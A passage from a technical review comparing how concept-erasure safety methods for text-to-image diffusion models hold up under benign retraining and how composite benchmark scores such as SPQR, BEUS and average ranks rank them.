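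Both formulas rank the methods in the same order, because both scores fall as harmfulness rises. But a score such as ESD's 0.684 is an improvement under the published formula and a loss under the other. Readers also can't work out $k$ from the scores alone, so they can't convert the scores into unsafe rates. If $k$ were 10 and harmfulness were a fraction, for example, the unsafe rate would have risen by 0.2 percentage points for RECE, 3.8 for ESD and 18.4 for AdvUnlearn.

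Under either formula, the score depends only on the change, so a method that removed almost nothing could score high. Publishing the unsafe rates before and after retraining, as Li and colleagues do, avoids both problems.

### Which data do the most damage

Nine of the eleven methods score lower after retraining on multilingual data than on general data. RECE falls from 0.980 to 0.740 and ESD from 0.684 to 0.291. The average score across all methods is 0.60 for the general set, 0.54 for French, 0.51 for Spanish, 0.39 for Arabic and 0.37 for Hindi. The photographs are of the same kind, so the captions probably explain most of the difference. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned mainly from English captions, and Arabic and Hindi use non-Latin scripts. Fitting these captions may require larger changes to the weights, although Alam and colleagues did not test this.

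Scores for the same method vary widely across caption languages. FMN scores 0.710 after training on Spanish captions but 0.042 after Hindi, and MACE scores 0.979 after Arabic but 0.606 after Hindi. Every run used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much another training run would differ, and small gaps between methods deserve little weight.

Retraining on artistic or medical images reduced safety less than retraining on general images for seven of the eleven methods, the exceptions being RECE, UCE, ESD and SPM. Medical scans usually reduced it less than artwork did. STEREO, for example, scored 0.960 after training on scans and 0.691 after training on artwork. Medical retraining may look less harmful than it is, because a model trained for 10 to 20 passes on X-rays and brain scans may draw something like a scan when given a violent prompt, and a detector would probably pass it as safe.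 The measurements of adherence and quality after retraining cover only models retrained on general images, so they can't show whether this happened.

Measured safety also depends on which harmful prompts are used. After full retraining on general data, ESD scores 0.684 on ViSU prompts and 0.607 on I2P, but only 0.020 on adversarial prompts. UCE scores 0.942 on ViSU and 0.384 on the adversarial prompts, while RECE, MACE and EraseDiff all score about 0.73 on the adversarial prompts. A model retrained on harmless data can therefore look fairly safe on ordinary harmful prompts but be much less safe on adversarial ones.

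### Whether adapters are gentler

Alam and colleagues conclude that adapters preserve safety better than full retraining. They reason that an adapter can change the model only in a limited set of directions, so it is unlikely to disturb the changes that made the model safe. The results support this for EraseDiff, SalUn, ESD, Scissorhands and STEREO, which score between 0.22 and 0.54 higher with adapters. But with adapters, AdvUnlearn falls from 0.159 to 0.087, SPM from 0.684 to 0.571 and UCE from 0.942 to 0.819. RECE, MACE and FMN score about the same either way.

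The paper suggests that adapters do more harm to methods whose safety depends on a narrow change to the model, such as AdvUnlearn and SPM. It lists UCE among the methods that spread their changes more widely, which doesn't fit UCE's lower score. Suriyakumar and colleagues got the opposite result for UCE. They saw no sign of erased concepts after adapter training and a slight return after full retraining. The two studies used different concepts and training settings, so the effect of adapters on UCE is still unsettled.

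Training length also confounds the comparison, because adapter training lasted one to three passes through the data and full retraining lasted 10 to 20. Shorter training could explain some or all of the higher scores, and it makes the lower scores of AdvUnlearn, SPM and UCE more worrying. A fair comparison would use the same number of passes, or train each model until it had learned the new material equally well.

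The score also falls as the adapter's rank increases. The rank sets how many independent directions the adapter can change in each layer. For UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score is 0.923 at rank 4, 0.819 at rank 8 and 0.671 at rank 16. It also falls with rank for AdvUnlearn, ESD and SPM, and for all four methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. UCE scores much lower after retraining with a rank-16 adapter than after full retraining.

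Training only the cross-attention layers also changes far fewer weights than full retraining, but it gives lower scores for seven of the eleven methods. UCE and RECE make their edits in these layers, and both lose more safety when only these layers are retrained than when all the weights are. The number of retrained weights is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

### Newer models and repair

The weakness isn't confined to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Alam and colleagues tested a few methods on newer models, and a 2026 revision of the paper added FLUX, which uses a transformer. These are the scores after full retraining:

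| Base model | ESD, general data | ESD, multilingual data | UCE, general data | UCE, multilingual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.942 | 0.571 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.688 | 0.308 | 0.937 | 0.584 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.603 | 0.321 | 0.861 | 0.601 |
| FLUX | 0.682 | 0.315 | 0.910 | 0.630 |

The scores are similar across models that work very differently, which suggests the problem lies mainly in the safety methods. AdvUnlearn also stays near the bottom, with general-data scores of 0.167 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.179 on XL. The evidence for FLUX covers only ESD and UCE.

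A user who knows about the problem could reapply the safety method after retraining. Alam and colleagues tried this with three methods and report recovery of 86% for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. They suggest that methods more resistant to retraining are also easier to repair, but three methods would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

The percentages are also ambiguous. The paper describes them as shares of the original safety level, but RECE's score of 0.980 suggests that it lost almost no safety in retraining, so a repaired model at 86% of its original level would be less safe than before the repair. More likely, the figures give the share of the lost safety that came back. Either way, the repair is incomplete, and the user has to know that the model needs it.

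### ResAlign

A developer can also try to prepare the model for retraining before releasing it. ResAlign, the method that Li and colleagues propose, simulates harmless retraining while it removes the harmful content, and penalises the model if the harm comes back. With $\theta$ as the current weights and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ as the weights after simulated retraining, it minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \beta\,[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)].$$

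The first term is low when the model is bad at removing noise from harmful pictures. The second term keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts close to the base model's. The third grows when retraining restores the model's ability to generate harmful pictures.

The third term is hard to optimise, because $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ depends on $\theta$ through a whole sequence of training steps. ResAlign avoids tracing every step by assuming that a short retraining ends near its starting point. It treats $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ as the weights $\theta'$ that minimise $L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\tfrac12\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$, where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the new pictures. Differentiating the condition for this minimum gives

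$$(I+H)\,x = g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $L_{\text{harm}}$ at the retrained weights, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{FT}}$ there, and $x$ is the gradient needed to update $\theta$. The program starts with $x=0$ and replaces it with $g-Hx$ five times, which approximates the solution without storing $H$ or the intermediate models. It repeats the simulation with different pictures, learning rates, optimisers and numbers of steps so that the model learns to resist more than one kind of retraining. The process takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

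ResAlign had an unsafe rate of 0.1% before retraining, 1.9% after retraining on DreamBench++ and 6.9% after retraining on DiffusionDB. The best of the other methods reached 10.4% and 22.1%, respectively, after retraining. With a different detector and set of prompts, ResAlign's lead after retraining on DiffusionDB was smaller, with a rate of 5.5% compared with 8.2% for ESD. On Stable Diffusion XL, ResAlign's rate rose from 3.3% to 4.4% after adapter training on DreamBench++ and to 5.9% after adapter training on DiffusionDB.

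Li and colleagues removed parts of the method and found that most of the protection came from varying the simulated retraining. On DreamBench++, the unsafe rate was 22.7% with no simulation, 18.3% with one fixed simulation, 3.2% when the pictures varied, and 1.9% when the training settings varied too.

A defence is of little use if it stops people from adapting the model. Models protected by ResAlign can still be adapted fairly well. After training on pictures of a particular dog, a ResAlign model produced images that resembled the dog almost as closely as the base model's did (0.947 against 0.953 on a CLIP similarity score). ResAlign also did little damage by the usual measures, with an FID of 18.2 against 16.9 for the base model and almost the same CLIPScore. But these measures can miss damage to prompt adherence. In tests by Koma and colleagues, the safety-first variant of ResAlign did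 badly on harmless prompts close to the erased concept.

ResAlign's main results also come from much lighter retraining than SPQR's. Its 200 steps used 200 pictures, counting repeats, while full retraining in SPQR uses 50,000 to 100,000. Li and colleagues found that the unsafe rate stayed low when they extended their test to 500 steps, but this is still far less training than in SPQR. ResAlign also assumes that retraining leaves the model close to where it started, which becomes less plausible the longer retraining lasts.

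### Projected gradient unlearning

Two members of the SPQR team took a different approach in Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method strengthens a model after another method has erased a concept. The developer first picks harmless things that look like the target, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls for a golf ball. The program runs prompts for these things through the model and records the activations in each layer. From the activations it builds a matrix $P$, which projects onto the main directions they occupy. It then continues the erasure for 100 steps, replacing each gradient $G$ with

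$$G - GP.$$

The procedure removes the part of each update that would affect the recorded directions, so the layers respond to the lookalikes almost as they did before. It takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence that simulates attacks during training.

The tests follow the ten-stage procedure from *The Illusion of Unlearning*. After ESD-u erased Van Gogh's style, retraining brought it back in up to 71.4% of pictures. With the extra step, the peak was 28.6%, below the 30% needed to count as revived. For golf balls erased with ESD-u, the extra step delayed revival from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 4. It made no difference for golf balls erased with ESD-x.

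The Van Gogh result is less secure than it looks. The published peak percentages for this style after retraining are all consistent with a test of 21 pictures. If the test did use 21, then 28.6% is six pictures, and a seventh would have crossed the threshold. The researchers also tried four settings for the number of directions to protect, and the style returned under two of them.

Later retraining can undo the erasure, although Aladawi and colleagues argue that the projection guarantees it can't. The procedure projects the gradients only during its own 100 steps. A user who later retrains the model uses ordinary gradients, which can move the weights in any direction, and the golf balls did come back. The study covers only Van Gogh's style and golf balls on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it provides no evidence that the method would keep nudity or violence from returning.

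## Combining the measurements into one score

The four measurements come in different units. The unsafe rate is a percentage, for example, while FID is a distance with no upper limit. To rank methods, an evaluator has to decide how much a gain in one property is worth relative to a loss in another. SPQR uses a formula for this, while other benchmarks use average ranks, plots or minimum requirements. The choice can change which method ranks first.

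### How SPQR builds its score

Alam and colleagues first convert each measurement to a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Safety $S$ is one minus the unsafe rate. Adherence $P$ is the model's average CLIPScore divided by that of unmodified Stable Diffusion 3 on the same prompts. They chose Stable Diffusion 3 because it follows prompts best within its family. Quality $Q$ places a method's FID between the worst and the best FID in the comparison:

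$$Q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{\text{FID}_{\text{worst}}-\text{FID}}{\text{FID}_{\text{worst}}-\text{FID}_{\text{best}}}.$$

The best method gets $1-\varepsilon$ and the worst gets $\varepsilon$, a small constant that keeps the quality score above zero. Robustness $R$ already lies between 0 and 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1R}.$$

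A low score has a large reciprocal, so one weak axis pulls the result down much further than it would in an ordinary average. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, RECE scores 0.938 for safety, 0.973 for adherence, 0.934 for quality and 0.980 for robustness, which gives

$$\frac{4}{1.066+1.028+1.071+1.020}=0.956.$$

EraseDiff is safer (0.988), but it scores 0.593 for adherence, 0.050 for quality and 0.726 for robustness:

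$$\frac{4}{1.012+1.686+20+1.377}=0.166.$$

An ordinary average would give EraseDiff 0.589, a middling grade for a model that draws badly and often ignores the prompt.

The combined score is most useful when two methods perform similarly before retraining but differently after it. On FLUX, ESD and UCE differ by at most 0.013 on safety, adherence and quality. But UCE holds up better after retraining on general data, so its SPQR score is 0.951, compared with 0.872 for ESD. The gap is wider with multilingual data, where UCE scores 0.852 and ESD scores 0.635.

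### What the scales do to the result

Once a model's safety score is high, further improvement barely changes its SPQR score. RECE's safety score of 0.938 means that the detectors flagged 6.2% of its images, and EraseDiff's 0.988 means that they flagged 1.2%. If RECE cut its rate fivefold to match EraseDiff's, its SPQR score would rise only from 0.956 to 0.968. A 5% fall in its CLIPScore would cancel that gain.

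Adherence does little to separate methods because their CLIPScores are close together. Yousaf and colleagues measured CLIPScores between 22.3 and 26.4 for their nine safety-aligned models, against 26.5 for the base model. Dividing by the base model's score gives even the worst model 0.84. SPQR divides by Stable Diffusion 3's score instead, so a low result can also reflect an older base model that followed prompts less well before safety alignment. Dividing by the base model's score would measure only the adherence lost to the safety method.

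Quality has the opposite problem, because the rescaling stretches whatever differences are present. Koma and colleagues report FID values from 17.46 to 73.11 for 17 models, but 14 of the models have values of 19.10 or lower. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the model at 19.10 gets a quality score of 0.92 in the full comparison. If the evaluator leaves out the three models with the highest FID, that model becomes the worst and gets 0.05, although its images haven't changed. If it scored 0.95 on each of the other axes, its SPQR score would drop from 0.94 to 0.17.

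Two methods can also switch order between the full comparison and the smaller one. Suppose another model has an FID of 18.0, a robustness of 0.70, and 0.95 on both safety and prompt adherence. It scores lower than the model with an FID of 19.10 in the full comparison (0.87 against 0.94) but higher in the smaller one (0.79 against 0.17).

The score of the worst method depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$. Alam and colleagues give 0.001 as an example value, but their published quality scores run from 0.050 to 0.950, which implies that they used 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, EraseDiff would score 0.004 instead of 0.166. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the method with the worst FID can't score above 0.174, even if it is perfect on every other measure. ESD's quality score on FLUX is 0.965, above the maximum of 0.950 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the scores for different base models evidently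 aren't on the same scale.

The paper also gives two scores for RECE. Its main table lists 0.956, which matches the formula, but the text says 0.608. The formula produces 0.608 if adherence is about 0.29, a typical CLIPScore before rescaling, so the lower figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the score. If so, rescaling alone raised the score for the same images by 0.35. Alam and colleagues advise readers to rely on the ranking of methods rather than the size of the scores, and this discrepancy is a good reason to do so.

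### How stable the ranking is

Alam and colleagues recalculated the ranking of their 11 methods under nine variations of the formula. Some variations use different weights $\lambda$, which multiply the four reciprocals. Others use a different temperature $\tau$, which divides the change in harmfulness in the robustness formula and so controls how sensitive the robustness score is to that change.

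| Change to the formula | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore without rescaling | 1.000 |
| Fixed FID range of 0 to 400 | 0.991 |
| Both of the above | 0.991 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.973 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.973 |
| Temperature of 5 | 0.964 |
| Double weight for safety | 1.000 |
| Double weight for robustness | 1.000 |
| Triple weight for robustness | 0.991 |

The top three methods stayed the same every time. According to the paper, the only reordering was at the bottom, where EraseDiff and FMN swapped places when the scaling of the measurements changed. The correlations show that there was more. For $n$ methods whose ranks move by $d_i$ places, the rank correlation is

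$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With 11 methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 0.991. A correlation of 0.973 requires at least three methods to move, and 0.964 also requires more than one such swap. It is unclear what the temperature checks varied, because the published robustness scores don't appear to come from the published formula.

The fixed FID range partly addresses the objection about rivals, because each method's quality score doesn't depend on the others. But this comparison includes methods with very high FID, which leave the rest bunched near the top of the scale. The ranking would be more fragile without them.

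A smaller flaw is that the formula always divides 4 by the weighted sum, whatever the weights add up to. Tripling the weight of robustness, RECE's best axis, therefore lowers its score from 0.956 to 0.642. Replacing the 4 with the sum of the weights would give 0.964. The fixed 4 doesn't affect rankings as long as every method is scored with the same weights, but scores with different weights can't be compared.

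Alam and colleagues also varied the learning rate of the harmless retraining between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the methods they tested ranked in the same order. They describe their standard setting as the middle of this range, but the rate they list, $10^{-4}$, is at the top.

None of these checks replaces CLIPScore with a structured test, though doing so could affect the score more than any of the changes above. In the tests by Yousaf and colleagues, MACE kept 90% of the base model's CLIPScore but only 60% of its GenEval score. For a method with 0.95 on the other three axes, lowering adherence from 0.90 to 0.60 would reduce SPQR from 0.94 to 0.83. The checks also leave out extra weight for adherence or quality, other values of $\varepsilon$, and other detectors.

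SPQR is best for a first look at many methods when the model is open and people are likely to retrain it. It can't show whether any of the methods is safe enough to release.

### Average ranks

For HUB, Moon and colleagues rank the seven methods on each of nine measures and average the ranks, which avoids rescaling the measures. UCE comes first with an average of 2.8, followed by Receler (3.3), SLD and AC (3.7 each), ESD (4.0), MACE (4.9) and Selective Amnesia (5.7).

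UCE has the best average although it ranks sixth of seven at removing the target. The average gives usefulness more weight than removal because five of the nine measures cover usefulness (image quality, alignment and neighbouring concepts), three cover whether the target still appears, and one covers computing time. If removal and usefulness had equal weight and computing time were excluded, Receler would lead with 2.8 and UCE would have 3.4.

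Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. Selective Amnesia takes about 29,980 minutes to remove a concept and MACE takes about 140, but they are only one rank apart on computing time. ESD and MACE are also one rank apart on the aesthetic score, where they differ by 0.003. Like a score on SPQR's quality axis, an average rank can change when another method is added to the comparison.

An average rank works as a rough overview when the measures have nothing in common, but it is a bad guide for someone who cares mainly about one kind of harm. Models edited with UCE to remove harmful content still produced it in 60% of images, compared with 65% for the base model.

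### Frontiers and minimum requirements

A frontier plot shows each method as a point, with one axis per measurement, and lets readers decide how much weight to give each measurement. A method is on the frontier, or Pareto-optimal, if no other method is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Readers who care only about these measurements can ignore any method that is not on the frontier.

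In HUB's averages, only Receler, SLD and UCE are on the frontier when methods are compared on removing the target concept and preserving its neighbours. Receler beats ESD, MACE and Selective Amnesia on both measures, and UCE beats AC on both. Adding a third measure, how well a model draws the rest of a prompt that names the target, puts six of the seven methods on the frontier. The same six remain with all nine measures, because only Selective Amnesia loses to another method (ESD) on every one. Frontiers become less useful as measures are added, and a trivial lead is enough to stay on one. UCE leads AC on neighbouring concepts by only 0.535 to 0.528.

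Plots with a single point per method can also mislead when the methods have an adjustable strength, since one may look better at preserving other concepts only because its developers used a low strength. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) therefore plot curves in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*. Their method changes the key and value matrices until the similarity between the target's new and original vectors falls below a chosen limit. They run it with several limits and vary the strength of competing methods that allow it. For each setting, they plot how often a classifier still recognises the target against CMMD, the distance between the new model's pictures and the original model's.

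Their method is Pareto-optimal for celebrities, art styles and intellectual property, and about as good as a competitor called DUO for nudity. For celebrities and styles, they measured the distance on both similar concepts and everyday captions. For nudity they used only everyday captions, so that plot can't show damage specific to pictures of clothed people. Curves like these can help people choose how strongly to apply a method, or discard weak candidates before anyone has agreed on weights.

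Minimum requirements suit decisions about release. The developer sets a limit for every axis and rejects any method that misses one, however well it does on the others. Unlike a ranking, this can show that no method is good enough. If a developer allowed harmful content in at most 10% of images from HUB's harmful prompts, all seven methods would fail, because the best of them, Receler, produced it in 27%.

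A fixed limit is unreliable for results close to it. Suppose the target may appear in less than 25% of images and the model must draw at least half of the neighbouring concepts. On HUB's averages, SLD passes with 22.8% and 50.2%. UCE preserves more neighbours (53.5%) but fails because its target rate is 25.0%. Sampling error alone could reverse results this close, so a developer should require the whole margin of error to fall within each limit.

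### Prompts that test two things at once

Separate averages can't show whether a model's failures fall on the same pictures. If 80% of pictures are safe and 80% match their prompts, the share that are safe and also match their prompts could be anything from 60% to 80%. An evaluator has to measure both properties on the same pictures to find the actual share.

*Trade-offs in Image Generation* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRIG-Bench, a benchmark with ten dimensions, including realism, content, style and toxicity. Each prompt targets two of them. For example, a prompt for a pastel drawing of a baby on a water slide at a party tests content and style. The benchmark has 40,200 prompts in 132 sets. Of these, 13,200 prompts in 42 sets are for generating images from text, and the rest are for editing images or placing a given subject in a new scene.

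For each dimension, a vision-language model rates the picture with a word such as "bad", "medium" or "good". These words have values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The score is the probability-weighted average of these values, multiplied by the highest probability. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is $0.7\times0.8=0.56$. Multiplying by the highest probability greatly lowers the score when the probabilities are spread across the words. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.22, less than half the 0.5 a picture gets when "medium" has a probability of 1.

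Zhang and colleagues then sort each pair of dimensions into four types. In a "synergy", at least 80% of pictures pass a threshold on both dimensions. In a "bottleneck", at least half fall below a threshold on both. In a "tilt", pictures tend to do well on one dimension at the expense of the other, and in "dispersion" there is no clear pattern. The synergy rule applies minimum scores to each picture separately, so a very realistic picture can't make up for one that shows the wrong thing.

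The toxicity and content results show why a single total would be a poor summary. Janus Pro and FLUX have nearly the same content score (0.69 and 0.68), but Janus Pro scores 0.33 on toxicity and FLUX 0.46, where higher appears to mean safer. The supplement to *Trade-offs in Image Generation* describes the relationship between toxicity and content as a conflict between following the user's intent and controlling safety. The toxic prompts combine demographic stereotypes with ordinary scenes, such as a construction site. When the stereotype is part of the request, a safe picture has to follow the prompt less fully, so low adherence may be the right outcome.

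TRIG-Bench tests general image models, not safety methods, and has no test of retraining. Its four labels also depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Paired prompts most help developers who want to find out why a model fails. For concept erasure, the most useful pairs would combine a harmless request with something close to the erased concept, such as a clothed person on a beach, so that a good picture must be both safe and complete.

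### Balance scores in papers on new methods

Papers that introduce an erasure method increasingly report a combined score of their own. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an overall score, $H_o$, alongside accuracy on erased and preserved concepts. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) reports one called UQ alongside unlearning accuracy and CLIPScore.

Saha and colleagues, in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, propose the Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS). It is the harmonic mean of

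$$x = 1-\frac{\text{ASR}}{100} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{FID})},$$

where ASR is the percentage of attacks that bring the concept back. Neither term depends on which other methods are in the comparison, which avoids the main problem with SPQR's quality axis.

The logarithm also puts the upper half of the scale practically out of reach. The base model in the paper has an FID of 14.23, for which $y$ is only 0.27, so a method that kept this FID and blocked every attack would have a BEUS of 0.42. If half of the attacks succeeded, the score would fall to 0.35. A rise in FID from 14 to 40, with every attack blocked, would lower the score by about the same amount, although few people would consider the two failures equally serious.

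Averaging over attacks also hides a method's weakness to a single attack. For AdvUnlearn with nudity erased, the six success rates in the paper average 17%, but one attack, which searches for an embedding that restores the concept, succeeds 68% of the time, and a real attacker would choose that one. The paper is also unclear about which measures its BEUS results include, because the main text uses only FID for usefulness while the appendix adds three others without giving a formula. BEUS is best suited to comparing successive versions of one method, with the attacks and the FID procedure unchanged.

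### The Eval-Unlearn leaderboard

Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, address the problem that every paper tests methods under different conditions. Their software runs 12 methods through the same set of nine measurements, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and lets other researchers add their own. The accompanying *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* ranks the 12 on removing nudity. It combines a safety score $S$ and a quality score $Q$ in a weighted average,

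$$\text{BenchScore} = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)Q,$$

once with $\alpha=0.6$ to favour safety and once with $\alpha=0.4$ to favour quality. The final ranking uses the average of the two.

SSD (selective synaptic dampening) scores higher than MACE when safety counts more (0.824 against 0.796), but lower when quality counts more (0.792 against 0.812). Overall, SSD is slightly ahead, with 0.808 against 0.804. Showing both weightings helps readers see that the better method depends on their priorities.

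Neither the leaderboard nor the paper defines $S$ and $Q$, but solving the equations for the two published scores gives $S=0.887$ and $Q=0.728$ for SSD, and $S=0.765$ and $Q=0.842$ for MACE. With these values, MACE ranks first when $\alpha$ is below about 0.48, and SSD ranks first when it is above. A harmonic mean would put MACE first by 0.802 to 0.800. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of weight and type of mean, which hardly anyone would defend strongly.

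The recovered values also show that $S$ includes more than the three attack success rates on the leaderboard. ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers have rates of zero on all three, but their safety scores are 0.86, 0.93 and 0.75. The difference may come from two of the software's nine measurements that the leaderboard leaves out. One very low score reduces a weighted average less than it reduces a harmonic mean. TraSCE has a quality score of only 0.05 but gets 0.488 overall, where a harmonic mean would give it 0.09.

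The leaderboard's sample sizes are a bigger concern. The published rates are all consistent with about 50 prompts from I2P, 10 from Ring-A-Bell and 12 from a third attack. A model with no failures in 10 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%. The FID values, between 126 and 242, are also far above those in other studies, as one would expect if the leaderboard used few pictures. AdvUnlearn, for example, has an FID of 126 on the leaderboard and 18.5 in the tests by Koma and colleagues.

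It is also odd that SSD ranks first with a TIFA score of 0.13 out of 1. MACE and AdvUnlearn score only 0.20 and 0.07 on the leaderboard, whereas Yousaf and colleagues measured about 0.63 for both, so the leaderboard probably calculates TIFA differently or on very few prompts. It also doesn't measure robustness to benign fine-tuning. For now, the leaderboard can help someone choose which methods to test properly, and the shared software may be more valuable than the ranking.

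### When the score becomes the goal

Alam and colleagues warn against using SPQR as a "standalone optimization target". They want readers to consider the score together with its four parts, because a developer who optimised it directly might satisfy the detectors without making the model safer. They give this warning in the supplement, while in the abstract they promote SPQR as a single leaderboard score.

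A model can gain points under this formula without improving in any way that users would notice. A developer could train against NudeNet and LlavaGuard to raise the safety score. Tuning for CLIPScore could raise the adherence score even if the model still draws the wrong number of objects. A researcher could add a badly broken method to the comparison, which would raise the quality score of nearly every other method. Publishing the raw unsafe rate, CLIPScore and FID next to the combined score would expose this last problem. Catching the other two would take a detector and an adherence test that the developer had not used.

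## What joint evaluation shows about current methods

No study has run every kind of test on the same set of trained models. The closest substitute is to compare results across studies, as the table below does for eight methods, although each team mostly trained or downloaded its own models. Koma and colleagues erased only nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured removal and composition; the table gives composition as the average change across the eight skills in T2I-CompBench++. For HUB, Moon and colleagues removed nudity, violence and disturbing content together from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the share of harmful images. The SPQR figures from Alam and colleagues are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with full retraining on general data. Yousaf and colleagues measured TIFA on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A dash means the study has no result.

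| Method | Nudity removed | Change in composition | Harmful share, HUB | SPQR safety | SPQR robustness | SPQR score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 64.7% | – | – | – | 76.3 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | 60.3% | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.940 | – |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5.1% | – | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 74.8 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | – | 0.920 | 0.684 | 0.865 | – |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | 34.4% | 0.996 | 0.657 | 0.842 | 62.6 |
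| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | – | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.809 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | – | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.411 | 63.1 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | – | – | – | – | – |
| ResAlign, utility variant | 100% | −2.8% | – | – | – | – | – |

RECE has the most consistent results. It removes more nudity than UCE, lowers both measures of prompt adherence only slightly, and is the most robust to retraining. It is weaker against deliberate attacks. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, 36.1% of prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack still produced nudity with RECE, compared with 0.3% with AdvUnlearn.

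AdvUnlearn resists attacks well but does poorly on harmless prompts and after retraining. SPM barely affects the model's abilities, but 41% of the test images still contain nudity. Its SPQR score is nevertheless higher than MACE's or SalUn's, so a good combined score doesn't guarantee thorough removal of unsafe content.

### Disagreements about safety

The studies agree on the order of the methods more closely than the table suggests. Koma and colleagues and Alam and colleagues tested ten of the same methods. Eight of them, all but AdvUnlearn and MACE, rank in the same order for removal and for SPQR safety, apart from ties and one reversal between UCE and ESD. Those two differ by only one image out of 200 in the nudity test.

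AdvUnlearn removed all the nudity in one study but has the second-lowest safety score in the other, probably because SPQR also tests violence and other harms. Alam and colleagues list AdvUnlearn among the methods that cover the categories unevenly. If they tested a version trained only against nudity, it would probably score low on the other harms.

MACE's results are harder to explain because they differ widely even for nudity. Nudity still appeared in 55% of images in the tests by Chatthee and colleagues, 39.9% in HUB and 10.5% in the tests by Koma and colleagues. Yousaf and colleagues found it in 6.3% of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts. In SPQR, the detectors flagged 0.4% of MACE's images across all harms. Both the prompts and the models differ between these tests. For HUB, Moon and colleagues trained MACE on two lists of harmful words instead of the usual one.

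Different copies of MACE probably also explain why it lost 15% on the shared GenEval tasks in Koma and colleagues' tests but 40.5% in Yousaf and colleagues' tests. AdvUnlearn lost about the same in both (10% and 10.9%), so the two teams' test procedures seem comparable. A more heavily damaged copy of MACE would probably also generate less nudity, which fits the lower rate Yousaf and colleagues found.

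### Whether UCE removes harmful content

UCE has the most contradictory results. It removes 93.5% of nudity in one study and gets the second-best SPQR score, but in HUB it barely changes the share of harmful images.

HUB's results by category rule out its wider range of harms as the reason. UCE did best on disturbing content, where the harmful share fell from 70.9% to 61.4%. The share fell from 71.8% to 68.2% for violence and only from 51.5% to 51.4% for nudity.

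The detector is a more likely explanation for UCE's poor result on HUB. HUB uses Q16, which responds to inappropriate content in general and may flag a suggestive picture of a clothed person. UCE did much better when Gong and colleagues used I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts instead. But Q16 can detect the removal of nudity. On the same HUB prompts, it flagged 22.5% of the images from SLD and 16.3% of those from Receler. The detector may therefore explain part of UCE's result, but probably not all of it.

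The remaining possible explanation is the difference in prompts. UCE changes the keys and values of listed words, so it should work best when a prompt names nudity outright. The 200 prompts used by Koma and colleagues seem to do this often, since the harmless versions turn phrases like "a naked man" into "a man". A language model wrote HUB's prompts around attributes of the harm, so they describe it more indirectly. Results from Chatthee and colleagues give this explanation some support. They erased only nudity and used a nudity detector, yet still found nudity in 41% of UCE's images on a third set of prompts, before running any attack.

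The choice of the 200 prompts may also inflate every method's results. The base model produced nudity for all of them. If the researchers picked them for that reason, any edit that changes the images will make some harmless by chance. FMN removed only 32%, so chance probably accounts for no more than about a third of the removals.

UCE's high SPQR score is weak evidence that it removes unsafe content. The main SPQR results include no safety score for the unmodified base model, so we can't tell from them how much any method improved safety. FMN removes little nudity but still scores 0.884 for safety, not far below UCE's 0.926. The SPQR prompts may therefore produce few flagged images even from a model that has hardly changed. If UCE's safety score were 0.397, the value implied by its share of harmful images in HUB, its SPQR score would fall from 0.940 to 0.70.

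UCE probably blocks nudity when the prompt names it, misses much of it otherwise, and does little about violence. This inference combines results from different models and prompts. To settle it, someone would have to run one UCE model on both prompt sets and check the images with both detectors.

### Why SalUn scores well in one test and fails another

In tests by Koma and colleagues, SalUn lost 70% of the base model's GenEval score, although its SPQR score of 0.809 suggests a reasonably useful model. SalUn drew a single requested object in 32.8% of images, down from 92.5% for the base model.

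The two teams' SalUn models may be about equally damaged. SPQR measures adherence with CLIPScore, and SalUn scores 14% below SPM, the best of the eleven methods. Koma and colleagues also computed CLIPScore, and their SalUn model scored 19% below the base model. The losses are similar when both studies use this kind of measurement, so the choice of metric probably explains most of the disagreement.

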